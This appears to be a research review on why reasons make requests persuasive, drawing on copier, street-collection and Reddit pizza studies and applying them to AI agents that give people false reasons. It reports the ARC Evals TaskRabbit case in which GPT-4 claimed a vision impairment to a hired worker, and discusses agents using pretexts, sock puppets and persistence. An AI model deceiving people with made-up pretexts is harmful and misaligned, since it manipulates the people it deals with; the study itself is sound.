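# Which Reasons Make AI-Generated Requests Persuasive to Wary People

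## What a reason adds to a request, and four accounts of why it works

People who ask a stranger for a favour usually say why they want it, and strangers agree more often when given a reason. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. They measure *compliance*, which means doing what one is asked, and usually report it as the share of people who comply. The subject has new practical importance because AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or submitting code, have begun to give false reasons to real people. How far the older findings apply to requests from AI agents depends on why reasons work, which psychologists and economists explain in different ways.

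The standard example comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, in which an experimenter approached people who were about to put money in a library photocopier. Some people heard a bare request: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" A second group heard the same request followed by "because I have to make copies", and a third heard it followed by "because I'm in a rush". Needing to make copies is a *placebic reason*, which has the form of a reason but adds no information, since everybody at a copier has to make copies. Being in a rush is a *sufficient reason*, which adds relevant information.

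A sufficient reason need not be true. A *pretext* is a false reason given to obtain compliance. Many pretexts are *appeals to need* (or sympathy appeals), which ask for help because the requester suffers or lacks something. Others are *excuses*, which blame a failure, fault or inability on something outside the speaker's responsibility. Pretexts are a tool of *social engineering*, which is getting access, money or information by deceiving people instead of breaking technical defences. This report focuses mainly on the *wary recipient*, who already suspects that the request or its sender may not be what it seems.

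At the copier, the experimenter spoke once, giving the reason with the request, and the other person agreed or refused. A reason given this way, before anyone has objected, is an *opening reason*, and most compliance experiments test this kind. An *answer to a challenge* is a reason given after the recipient has voiced doubt, and the best-known AI cases depend on such answers. *The TaskRabbit example*, from ARC Evals, includes a transcript in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 claimed a vision impairment to a hired worker. The worker had already solved one visual puzzle on a plain request and had just asked whether the client was a robot. A recipient who asks such a question has stopped going along out of habit, but the requester also learns from the question exactly which doubt to address. A finding about opening reasons may therefore not hold for answers, and it isn't obvious whether a given reason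 would work better or worse as an answer.

### Scripts

Langer and colleagues explained the responses to the copier requests with scripts. A script is a sequence of events so familiar that a person can follow it without attending to the particulars. The script they proposed was "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". The listener notices that the favour is small, hears something where a reason would normally go, and agrees without considering what the reason is.

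The three wordings can test this. A listener who weighs information should treat the placebic reason like no reason, since both convey the same amount, while one who follows the script should treat it like the claim to be in a rush. People behaved as if following the script for small favours but not for large ones. Langer and colleagues had expected this difference because they held that thought returns when compliance takes effort or when the message has an unfamiliar structure.

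They also tested structure in writing. They collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo, asking only that they return it to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten who got it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 60% of those whose memo was signed or worded as a demand. The groups were tiny, and the difference reaches the usual 5% level only on a one-tailed test. Still, the memo gave no reason, and it is the closest thing in this early work to an on-screen message from someone the reader cannot see.

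Langer and colleagues used "mindless" narrowly, to mean that people miss the details that matter to the decision, and they conceded that the people at the copier may simply have been thinking about something else. They also worried that participants in laboratories become self-conscious, which inhibits habit. A wary recipient is in much the same state. Langer and colleagues don't list suspicion among the things that bring thought back, so applying their theory to wary people is an inference, but it seems a fair one because somebody who is looking for a catch is reading the content. If so, a placebic reason should do nothing for an AI agent that writes to a wary person, even when the favour is small, but a reason with real content should still help.

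### Attribution and sympathy

Attribution theory concerns the causes people see behind events, and the psychologist Bernard Weiner used it to explain why people help. When someone needs help, others want to know why. *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation* (Weiner, 2018) sorts the causes they find by whether they lie inside or outside the person, whether they last, and whether the person could control them.

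Of these, only *controllability* decides between sympathy and anger. It is how far the requester could have prevented the cause of the need. Weiner (2014), in *The Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, connects it to responsibility, since people blame someone only for what that person could have changed. An observer who puts a person's poverty down to laziness gets annoyed and keeps away, but one who puts it down to illness feels sympathy and then helps. "I'm in a rush" doesn't tell the listener whether the requester could have prevented the rush. The requester may have overslept or had a train cancelled, and on Weiner's account people should be more willing to let someone go first at the copier if the cause was the train.

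A meta-analysis that Weiner and three colleagues published in 2004 covered 39 studies and more than 8,000 people. Controllability was associated with less sympathy (−0.48) and more anger (0.52). Sympathy was associated with more help (0.39), while anger made little difference (−0.09). Multiplying the figures along each route gives roughly −0.19 through sympathy and −0.05 through anger, which suggests that controllability reduces help mostly by reducing sympathy. The model fitted no worse when Weiner and colleagues removed the direct link from controllability to help, so Weiner concludes that thoughts about causes affect helping only through feelings. Some of the 39 studies used imagined situations, in which people could express sympathy without having to give anything up.

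Ordinary people know this without the theory. Weiner asks readers to guess whether a student who missed class will tell the teacher that he went to the beach or that he was ill, and expects them to laugh at the first option. Excuses can work only because speaker and listener share this knowledge. So any writer who understands well how people explain themselves, including a language model, can choose the kind of cause that produces sympathy.

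The chain depends on what the helper believes about the cause, so a made-up illness should move a believing helper as much as a real one. The model leaves out doubt, which is its weak point for explaining how wary people respond. The natural extension is that a wary recipient who half believes the story feels some of the sympathy. An AI agent should then get more compliance from a false reason that names an uncontrollable cause than from one that names a controllable cause, and differences in sympathy should account for the gap.

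### The truth default

Both accounts so far leave out belief, which is where the communication researcher Timothy Levine begins. The *truth default* is the tendency to believe what one is told unless something prompts suspicion. In its strong form, it never occurs to people that the other person might be lying. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example from psychology experiments, where research assistants often pose as fellow participants. The real participants almost never suspect this. Nobody has asked them to judge anyone's honesty, so they make no judgement.

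This state lasts until some event ends it, which Levine calls a trigger. A questionnaire item about honesty is enough, and presumably so is an odd request or a warning from the security department. People then consider whether the message is false, but they do not become sceptics. In an experiment published in 1990, Levine and Steve McCornack warned some participants about possible deception. Levine recalls in *Truth Default Theory* that even the highly suspicious group still leaned towards believing, and adds that he has never found the opposite lean in his own data. The 1990 participants were judging their romantic partners, whom they had more reason to trust than an unknown account. A replication in 2011 also found that warnings reduced the lean towards believing without removing it.

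Suspicion makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and Levine finds that the gains and losses roughly cancel out. A warning makes people more suspicious of everyone without making them better judges. Their judgement improves when they can assess the content of what they hear, by asking whether it is plausible, what motive the speaker has and whether the facts support it.

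This implies that wariness should reduce recipients' belief in a false reason written by AI, but not to near zero. It should also reduce their belief in the reasons honest senders give, unless they have facts to check those reasons against. One experiment could test both predictions.

### Cheap talk

Economists ask which requesters would have an interest in giving a particular reason. *Cheap talk* is a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the recipient cannot check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example to explain when such a message can inform anyone. Rayco, a company, has a demanding job and an easy one. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco does not and thinks high and low ability are equally likely. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, because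 it would wear her out, and 1 from the easy one. Either way she does best by telling the truth, so Rayco can believe her.

If the demanding job instead pays so well that a less able Sally also gets 2 from it, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and her claim will carry no information. Rayco gains 1 from putting an able person in the demanding job, 3 from putting a less able person in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally is equally likely to be able or less able, Rayco gains 0.5 on average by giving her the demanding job and 1.5 by giving her the undemanding one. Rayco therefore ignores her claim and gives her the undemanding job, which leaves her worse off if she is able and was telling the truth.

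Most requests between acquaintances fall in the middle. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, survey a model of such cases that applies easily to requests for help. The urgency of a need ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The recipient wants to give help that fits the true level, while the requester wants help that fits a level higher by a small amount, *b*. Each has a loss proportional to the square of the gap between the help given and the help they want. If the requester can say only "urgent" or "not urgent", the dividing line is the level at which the requester does equally well with either word, which is ½ − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, so seven requesters in ten say "urgent" and the recipient still learns something from the word. When *b* is 0.25, the line reaches zero, so everyone says "urgent" and the recipient learns nothing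 from it.

A fraudster is beyond even that point, because they want compliance whatever the facts are. Economists would therefore tell a wary recipient to give a reason weight only to the extent that a dishonest requester would find it hard to give. It might be hard because it requires some sacrifice, or because the recipient can make an *independent check*, a test of the request that uses a source the requester does not control. By this standard, "I'm in a rush" deserves no more weight from a stranger than "I have to make copies", since people who aren't in a hurry would also like to go first.

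Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory implies they should. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Blume and colleagues suggest that credulous listeners may have learned to trust in situations where taking words at face value served them well. But a wary recipient has by definition started to ask Farrell and Rabin's question, so the theory should fit that person better than most. It predicts that an AI agent's uncheckable reason, however informative it sounds, will get no more compliance than a bare request.

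The four predictions are these.

| No. | Account | Prediction for an AI-written false reason and a wary recipient | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scripts | A placebic reason wins no more compliance than no reason, but an informative one still helps | A placebic reason still raises compliance |
| 2 | Attribution | An uncontrollable cause wins more compliance than a controllable one, through sympathy | The kind of cause makes no difference, or sympathy does not explain it |
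| 3 | Truth default | Wariness lowers belief in false reasons without ending it, and lowers belief in true ones too | Wary people reject nearly all false reasons and go on believing true ones, with no facts to check |
| 4 | Cheap talk | An informative reason that the recipient cannot check wins no more compliance than no reason | Such a reason raises compliance |

Predictions 1 and 4 contradict each other about informative reasons, so a good experiment would rule out at least one of them. Predictions 2 and 3 are compatible with each other but hard to reconcile with prediction 4.

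### What changes when a machine writes the reason

None of the four accounts includes authorship as a factor, so on a strict reading, a pretext from a language model should work exactly as well as the same pretext from a person. But using a model does change the circumstances, starting with what it takes to produce a pretext.

A carefully written, specific message used to take somebody's time, so it gave at least weak evidence that the sender was serious. The best field evidence on what happens when it no longer takes that time comes from job applications, where the request is for work and the cover letter supplies the reason. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines more than five million applications on Freelancer.com, an online labour market that in April 2023 gave some members a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job. The button made letters echo the job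 posts more closely, and the workers whose letters had been most generic gained the most. Employers could not see who had used it. After the launch, the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%.

The pattern is close to what the cheap-talk account implies, although cover letters are mostly not pretexts, and GPT-4, which came out a month before the button, may have caused some of the drop. The drop was larger among experienced employers, who perhaps noticed sooner that the letters had changed. It also affected letters that people had written without the tool. Employers instead put more weight on workers' past record on the platform, which disadvantages newcomers, who have none. The correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%.

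*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same platform to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in that market hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able Sally's trouble with Rayco is a small example of this. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages in the months they observed, so the simulation is best read as showing where the process could end.

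Low cost also lets a model write a separate story for each recipient, whereas a human fraudster with one story must hope that it suits the person who receives it. A model can also use several *sock puppets*, false online identities that someone creates to support their own case. In the theoretical models that Blume and colleagues survey, a listener can sometimes learn the truth by comparing what two biased informants say, because a lie by one of them shows up as a disagreement. This defence does not work if the same author controls both informants.

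When a recipient questions a request, answering takes a person time and some nerve, and many people who are bluffing will give up and try someone else. Persistence was never a very good sign of sincerity, and it is now a worse one because an AI agent can produce the fifth answer as easily as the first.

The recipient of a written message also has no face or voice to go by, but this may matter less than it seems. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore specific behaviours, such as averted eyes, and the general impression a speaker gives, because many honest people seem shifty and many liars do not. Levine also advises them to focus on content and to learn as much as they can about the situation before they ask anything. The missing history is a more serious loss, because judging whether a story is plausible requires knowing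 something about the person telling it and how it fits with what they said and did before. If an agent invented the identity last week, there is no real past to compare the story with, and the agent will have made up any past it offers.

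## Experiments with empty reasons at the copying machine

Langer and colleagues ran their copier experiment on 120 adults, 68 men and 52 women, at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages, asked to go first, and either gave no reason, gave the placebic reason or said they were in a rush. Each person heard one of these requests, chosen at random.

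A favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if the other person had fewer. To compare the two, the experimenter waited for an answer and then counted the copies the person made. The head counts below are calculated from the proportions in the paper.

| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
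| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Both together | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but no better than giving no reason for large ones, as the script account predicts.

The design has two weaknesses. First, people partly sorted themselves into the two rows by how much they had to copy, which is why 74 favours counted as large and only 46 as small. A person with one page to copy may differ in other ways from a person with a whole chapter, so comparisons of wordings within a row are more reliable than comparisons between the rows. Second, a man who knew the hypotheses ran half of the sessions, and a woman who did not know them ran the rest. People agreed more often when the woman asked. The wording made a similar difference for both experimenters, but with about 15 people in each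 small-favour group, each experimenter could have tried a given wording on only seven or eight of them, too few to reveal much.

Two further experiments used written messages, and neither tested a reason. In one, Langer and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 40 doctors and to 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. It asked five pointless questions, such as whether the bus or the subway is more enjoyable. The covering letter either requested or demanded a reply, and it was either signed or unsigned. The team guessed that people were used to signed requests and unsigned demands. Doctors returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with these familiar kinds of letter and 32% of the others. The team had expected the kind of letter to matter less to the general public, but the public returned only 20% of the questionnaires with familiar letters and 37% of the others. The team decided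 afterwards that their idea of a normal letter fitted only people like themselves.

That is why they collected real memos before the experiment with secretaries. Nine secretaries returned the memo when the request was unsigned, the most for any version, but that was only slightly more than the seven out of ten who returned it when the same request was signed. Overall, 27 of the 40 returned the memo. That looks like routine behavior, although a secretary might also deliberately decide that returning a pointless memo is safer than ignoring it.

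### What 120 people can show

A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with new people. As a rule of thumb, a difference less than two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance. For a share *p* of *n* people, the squared standard error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error of a difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For small favours, this is √(0.60 × 0.40/15 + 0.93 × 0.07/15), or about 0.14.

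| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error | Two standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebic reason against no reason, all favours | 12.5 | 11 | −10 to 35 |
| Placebic reason against no reason, small favours | 33 | 14 | 5 to 62 |
| Effect for small favours minus effect for large ones | 33 | 19 | −4 to 71 |

The results for all participants combined are consistent with a placebic reason being either useful or slightly harmful. The difference for small favours passes the rule of thumb, but the formula is unreliable when only one person in a group refuses. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

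The last row of the table matters most to the script account because it compares the effect of an empty reason on small and large favours. The range for the difference includes zero, so the figures fit a moderate effect that is the same for every favour as well as a strong effect that disappears as the favour grows.

Langer and colleagues planned their comparisons in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely than if they had searched through many subgroups. Their main test for small favours compared the two groups that heard a reason, combined, with the group that heard none, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. In the matching test for large favours, 42% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush and 24% agreed otherwise, but this difference was not significant at that level (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10). So even the unsurprising finding that a good reason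 helps with a large favour is uncertain in these data.

### How the size of the favour dropped out

Most people who know of this experiment know a simpler version, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in a 2003 article based on his Nobel lecture. He wrote that people rejected plain requests but accepted "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation". *Generalization and truth* (Liberman, 2009) compares this account with the experiment's published table. In the table, people accepted 37.5% of plain requests overall, and 60% when the favour was small. They refused half of the requests with empty reasons overall, and 76% when the favour was large.

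A reader defended Kahneman by arguing that he was writing about moments when people don't monitor their own thinking, so only the small favours mattered. But Kahneman's account is wrong about those too, because most people who heard a plain request for a small favour said yes. Liberman's main objection is that Kahneman turned a difference in how often two groups agreed into a statement about what people do, as if everyone behaved that way.

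Popular books on persuasion went further and credited the word "because" itself. *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) quotes one such book, by Robert Cialdini and two co-authors, on the word's "unique motivational influence". The copier experiment can't support this claim, since the two requests that contained "because" were also longer than the one that didn't, as Liberman points out. He adds that the placebic request was so self-absorbed that people may have granted a small favour out of pity, amusement or reluctance to argue. Anyone who agreed for one of these reasons had listened to the request.

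### Folkes's objection and the reply

Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested at copying machines whether a bad reason works as well as a good one, as it should if listeners only check that a request includes something presented as a reason. In her first study, of 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter's reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". The requester could control the first cause but not the second. Her second and third studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the 1978 requests. The controllable reasons again did worse, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. In a fourth study, Folkes told 69 undergraduates to think about the requests, and their pattern of compliance suggested that they had.

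The lower compliance with "I don't want to wait" is hard to explain with the script account, because the sentence has the same structure as the other requests and people still responded to its content. Folkes's failure to reproduce the original pattern is weaker evidence against the account, because an experiment on 42 people could detect only a very large effect, and even her largest study was smaller than the original. "I don't want to wait" is also not an empty reason. It makes the requester look bad, which could lower compliance even if a truly empty reason raised it.

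Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal that Folkes's results gave them no cause to change their position that people are mindful at some times and not at others. This is consistent with their 1978 paper, which set limits on the effect from the start. But it is a much weaker claim than the one that became famous, and it is useful for prediction only if one can say beforehand whether people will be mindful when they receive a request. They had proposed that people respond mindlessly when a request takes little effort and has a familiar structure. Folkes's results suggest that people can notice a reason's content even when the wording is familiar.

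In *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, Benassi and colleagues (1993) reproduced the 1978 pattern of compliance but also showed that people were mindful in situations that were supposed to make them mindless. They concluded that compliance is a poor measure of mindlessness. A person can notice that "I have to make copies" explains nothing and still agree, because copying five pages takes little time and refusing feels rude.

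If an empty reason works because the listener isn't paying attention, suspicion should remove the effect. If it works because refusing someone to their face is awkward, a wary person might still comply at a copier, but would have little awkwardness to avoid when reading a message from an AI agent.

### Later tests, including one by text message

Heino and colleagues knew of only one published direct replication of the copier experiment, by Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer in 2009. Psychologists often express such results as *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, and call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Compared with giving no reason, Key's team found a *d* of 0.67 for the placebic reason and 0.69 for the real one. If 60% of people would agree to a plain request, an effect of 0.67 would raise agreement to about 83%, using a common conversion. But the team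 excluded 34 of its 163 participants, more than enough to change a result of this kind. No preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, appears to exist.

Tests that changed the setting found smaller effects. Heino and colleagues calculated effects from two of them. In a 1998 experiment by Pollock and colleagues, reasons of either kind had an effect of 0.43 on small requests, or 0.22 without one extra group that heard a more persuasive message. In a 1995 experiment by Slugoski, the effect was 0.15 for requests that people saw as small and 0.21 for those they saw as large, although the original theory implies a greater effect for small requests. An effect of 0.2 would raise agreement from 60% to about 68%, which would matter to a large-scale sender but which an individual would hardly notice. When Heino and colleagues pooled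 the good and bad reasons in Folkes's studies, the effect was practically zero.

They also ran their own trial with students aged about 18 at Finnish vocational schools, who had agreed to wear a device that records movement. Of 375 students, 280 accepted daily text reminders. They randomly assigned these students to get either plain reminders or ones that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The median student wore the device for 4,808 minutes with reasons and 4,909 minutes without. The trial was large enough to rule out an effect size of more than about 0.3 in either direction.

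Reading a message from someone out of sight is more like dealing with an AI agent than being asked a favour at a copier. But the students had already agreed, and their most likely problem was forgetting, which a reason does not prevent. Heino and colleagues had also planned to stop after analysing one group, but extended the trial when they saw no difference. They used Bayesian methods partly because doing so makes ordinary *p*-values unreliable. They suggest that reasons of this kind may help only face to face and before people have made up their minds.

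People comply less with written requests than with spoken ones. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) reports an experiment in which researchers invited holidaymakers to take a 15-minute psychological test. When researchers came to their hotel rooms, 56% agreed, compared with 28% by telephone. Only 6% agreed when the researchers left a written invitation at the door, which people could ignore without having to refuse anybody.

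### Fright followed by relief

The strongest evidence for thoughtless compliance comes from people who have just had a scare. Dolinski and Ryszard Nawrat placed papers that looked like police fines under the windscreen wipers of illegally parked cars. Drivers who picked up the paper found that it was an advertisement for a hair-growth product or an appeal for blood donors. A student then asked these relieved drivers to fill in a survey about traffic, and 62 of 100 agreed. The rate was lower among drivers who found the same papers on the car door, where Polish police never leave fines (37 of 100), and among those who found no paper (18 of 50).

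Drivers who got a real fine did not become more compliant, so fear alone was not enough. The pleasure of relief did not explain the difference either. Dolinski argues that fear starts a plan of action, such as fleeing or watching for danger, and that when the threat disappears, the plan stops before another has replaced it. The person may also be preoccupied with what nearly happened. In either case, they have little attention left for the request.

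In another experiment, they blew a whistle at people crossing a street illegally. The pedestrians turned round, saw that there was no police officer, and then met someone with a collecting box. Others crossed without hearing a whistle and met the same collector. When giving an empty reason, the collector asked for money "because we have to collect as much money as possible". When giving a real reason, the collector named a student charity and said the money would pay for a holiday camp for mentally disabled children.

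| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whistle: gave at once | 11.3% | 15.1% | 58.5% |
| No whistle: asked a question | 49% | 57% | not reported |
| Whistle, then relief: gave at once | 38.7% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Whistle, then relief: asked a question | 20% | 8% | not reported |

The placebic reason nearly doubled giving among the relieved pedestrians, who behaved like the people asked for a small favour at the copier. It added almost nothing to giving among the undisturbed pedestrians, although a few coins are a small favour too. More than half of the undisturbed pedestrians asked the collector something instead. The giving figures leave out people who asked questions, some of whom may have given later. The real reason was informative, but it also identified the organisation and appealed to sympathy, so its success doesn't show that information alone persuades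 people.

Nobody had warned the undisturbed pedestrians about fraud, but their usual caution with a stranger who wants money was enough to make the empty reason nearly useless. The same empty reason worked on the relieved pedestrians, who asked almost no questions. A wary person is therefore probably least protected just after an alarming message has turned out to be harmless, and would do well to wait before answering the next request.

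### Large and unusual requests

In the copier experiment, the same share of people agreed to a large favour with an empty reason as with no reason (6 of 25 in each group). This is the best evidence that an AI agent gains nothing by attaching an empty reason to a large request. But with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a true gain or loss of up to about 24 points. The favour was also "large" only in that the person had to wait while someone else copied a longer document. Handing over a password or approving a payment is a much bigger step, so applying the result to such requests requires assuming that people keep thinking harder as the stakes rise, which is reasonable but was not tested in any copier study.

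Langer and colleagues expected an unfamiliar message to make people think again, which would normally make an empty reason less effective. But people usually refuse strangers who ask for money on the street out of habit, and an odd request can help the requester by interrupting that habit. The *pique technique* uses an unusual request to stop the listener from refusing automatically. Dolinski describes the first test, by Santos, Leve and Pratkanis in 1994. A young woman posing as a beggar got money from more people when she asked for 17 or 37 cents than when she asked for a quarter or any change. The odd amounts also made people curious, with 11% of passers-by questioning the odd request, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one.

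Jerry Burger and colleagues used those questions in 2007 to test whether the listener had begun to think. The beggar in their study asked for either 37 cents or any change. When someone asked what the money was for, the beggar said it was for either a stamp or "some things", which is almost no answer.

| Request and response | People | Gave money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 117 | 18.8% | $0.07 |
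| 37 cents, passer-by asked nothing | 143 | 25.9% | $0.10 |
| 37 cents, passer-by asked and heard "a stamp" | 31 | 87.1% | $0.38 |
| 37 cents, passer-by asked and heard "some things" | 30 | 70.0% | $0.37 |

Of the 204 people who heard the odd request, 85 (42%) gave, more than twice the share for the ordinary request. Most of the increase came from those who asked a question. Among them, the share who gave was 17 percentage points lower after the vague answer, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show whether that gap is real. Dolinski therefore goes too far in treating the content of the answer as irrelevant because the average gifts were almost equal. The experiment does show that a nearly empty answer did not put most of these people off.

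Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing a reply to a challenge rather than an opening reason. Burger's team offers two explanations. Talking to a stranger, even briefly, may lead people to treat the stranger as an acquaintance, whose small requests they usually grant. Or the people who asked may already have decided to give. Because people chose whether to ask, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. "What is it for?" also expresses curiosity more than suspicion, and someone who asks whether the sender is a robot or a fraud may be much harder to satisfy with a vague reply.

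A related method puts the odd wording first and an empty justification after it. In experiments by Davis and Knowles that Dolinski reports, door-to-door sellers of charity cards gave the price either as three dollars or as 300 pennies, which they then explained was three dollars. Some added "It's a bargain". Adding the phrase made little difference among people who heard the ordinary price. In one study 35% bought with or without it, and in another 30% bought with it and 25% without it. When the sellers gave the price in pennies and then called it a bargain, 65% to 70% bought. Calling it a bargain before giving the price in pennies removed the advantage. In a later meta-analysis of 14 studies, Carpenter and Boster found that the method works and that the quality of the argument after the odd wording did not matter.

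All these unusual requests were for small sums, and nearly all went to people whose first impulse was to say no. Dolinski expects an odd request to reduce compliance where people normally say yes, because it interrupts their habit of agreeing. An AI agent that imitates a colleague's routine request for a file would then be less likely to succeed if it sounded strange, while one that writes as a stranger might start a conversation it would not otherwise have had. Asking a question is a good start for the recipient, but 21 of the 30 people who were told "some things" gave the beggar money anyway.

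## Experiments on appeals to need and sympathy

The real reason in the Polish street experiment combined an appeal to sympathy with the name of a charity. To isolate sympathy, experimenters have to keep the request and the need the same and change only whether the requester could have avoided the need.

### Whose fault the need is

A student who has missed a lecture needs the class notes just as much after a ski holiday as after eye surgery, but only the holiday was a choice. Weiner used a request for notes in the first of the six experiments in *A cognitive (attribution)-emotion-action model of motivated behavior* (1980). Participants rated whether they would lend the notes, given different causes of the need. Ratings were lowest when the cause was something about the student that the student could have controlled, such as a lack of effort. They were higher for low ability and poor teaching,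 which a student can't control. Participants didn't have to lend anything, so the ratings show only what they expected they would do.

Barnes, Ickes and Kidd made a similar request by telephone in an experiment published in 1979. A caller posing as a classmate asked students for their notes, blaming either a lack of ability to take good notes or a lack of effort. The students were more helpful when the caller blamed ability. They believed a real classmate was asking, so their responses are better evidence about behaviour than ratings of an imaginary request. They also couldn't see the caller, just as people can't see an AI agent that asks them for something.

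Two other experiments on real behaviour support the same conclusion. In Folkes's copying machine experiment, feeling sick was a better reason than not wanting to wait. *Attributional style moderates the impact of causal controllability information on helping behavior* reports that, in a natural setting, people got more help when their need did not come from their own negligence. Helping also depended on whether the helper habitually saw misfortune as avoidable or as bad luck, so the same story may not persuade every reader.

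The figures for Weiner's model come from *A meta‐analytic review of help giving and aggression from an attributional perspective* (Rudolph, Roesch, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2004), which covers 64 investigations with more than 12,000 people. Thirty-nine of the investigations concern helping and the rest concern aggression. The results were similar across cultures, in published and unpublished work, and for real and imagined events. Adding the routes through sympathy and anger gives a correlation of about −0.23 between controllability and help. If half of all requesters were to blame for their need and half of all requests succeeded, a correlation of this size would mean that about 62% of the blameless requesters got help, compared with 38% of the others.

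Weiner calls the findings of attribution research "definitively replicable". That seems fair for the effect of blame on what people say they would do, but the role of sympathy is less certain. Reisenzein (2014) notes that most of these studies tested the links with causal modelling, which checks whether people's answers fit an assumed chain of causes. Someone who has already decided to help may report more sympathy afterwards, and their answers could still fit the chain.

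In an imagined case, the experimenter also tells participants as fact that the student had eye surgery, whereas a wary recipient hears it from the person who wants something. These studies don't show how much of the effect remains when people only partly believe the story.

### Pizza for strangers

Random Acts of Pizza is a community on the discussion site Reddit where people ask strangers to buy them a pizza. Its givers are closer to the position of a wary recipient, because anyone could ask and they usually could not confirm a lost job or an empty bank account. In *How to Ask for a Favor*, Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014) collected the community's entire history from December 2010 to September 2013. They analysed only the 5,728 requests from users who had asked once, because the community recorded who had received a pizza but not which request had succeeded. All of these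 users wanted a pizza and offered nothing tangible in return, and 24.6% of their requests succeeded.

Software first sorted the requests into topics by the nouns they contained. Requests in a group about jobs, rent and unemployment succeeded 31.9% of the time, and those in a group about waiting for a paycheck 32.3%. Requests about visiting friends, birthdays and films did worst, at 17.0%. Not every group about hardship did well, though. Requests in one that mentioned bills, food stamps and parents succeeded only 23.6% of the time, slightly below the average.

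They then used word lists to detect five kinds of story and estimated how each feature of a request was associated with success when the other features were equal. The table converts their estimates into odds, the number of successes for each failure. A success rate of 24.6% means odds of about one to three. A figure above 1 in the middle column means requests with the feature were more likely to succeed.

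| Feature of the request | Odds of success multiplied by | Two standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|
| Requester had posted in the community before | 3.8 | 2.8 to 5.3 |
| Picture | 2.2 | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| Promise to return the favour or pass it on | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Each additional 100 words | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Thanks | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Story about a job | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Story about family | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
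| Story about money | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Story about being a student | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Story about a craving or a party | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

The kind of story made a moderate difference. Althoff and colleagues estimated that a 50-word request about a craving would succeed 9.8% of the time, and one of the same length about jobs and money 19.4% of the time. Adding a picture to the request about jobs and money would raise its success rate to about 35%. If the requester also wrote 100 more words, gave thanks and promised to help someone else later, the rate would rise to 56.8%.

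In a sample of about 2,000 posts, only 84 included a picture, and 86% of those pictures showed some kind of evidence, such as an empty fridge, a termination letter or the requester. Althoff and colleagues think the pictures conveyed need and urgency and made givers more trusting. But the data end in 2013, when faking such a picture took some effort. Image generators have removed most of that effort, so a picture now deserves less weight than the Reddit givers apparently gave it.

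The promises are a good test of cheap talk, because anyone could make one and nobody enforced them. Of the successful requesters who promised to return the favour or pass it on, 9.9% had given someone a pizza by the end of the data, compared with 5.9% of all successful requesters. The promise was therefore slightly informative, although most who made it had not yet kept it. Requests that included a promise still succeeded more often than those without one. If the promise itself persuaded the givers, this is some evidence against the prediction that uncheckable statements don't persuade wary people.

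The stories and photos may not have caused the requests to succeed. People chose their own stories, and those who wrote about losing a job may have differed in other ways from those who wanted pizza for a party. They may have written more convincingly or replied to questions in the comments. Someone whose fridge is empty can also photograph it more easily than someone who made the story up, so requests with photos may have done better partly because they came from people who would have seemed sincere anyway. Althoff and colleagues adjusted for the length of the request, the requester's standing on Reddit and the time of posting, but they say they cannot claim that the features caused the success. Researchers could settle the question by posting the same request with randomly chosen reasons.

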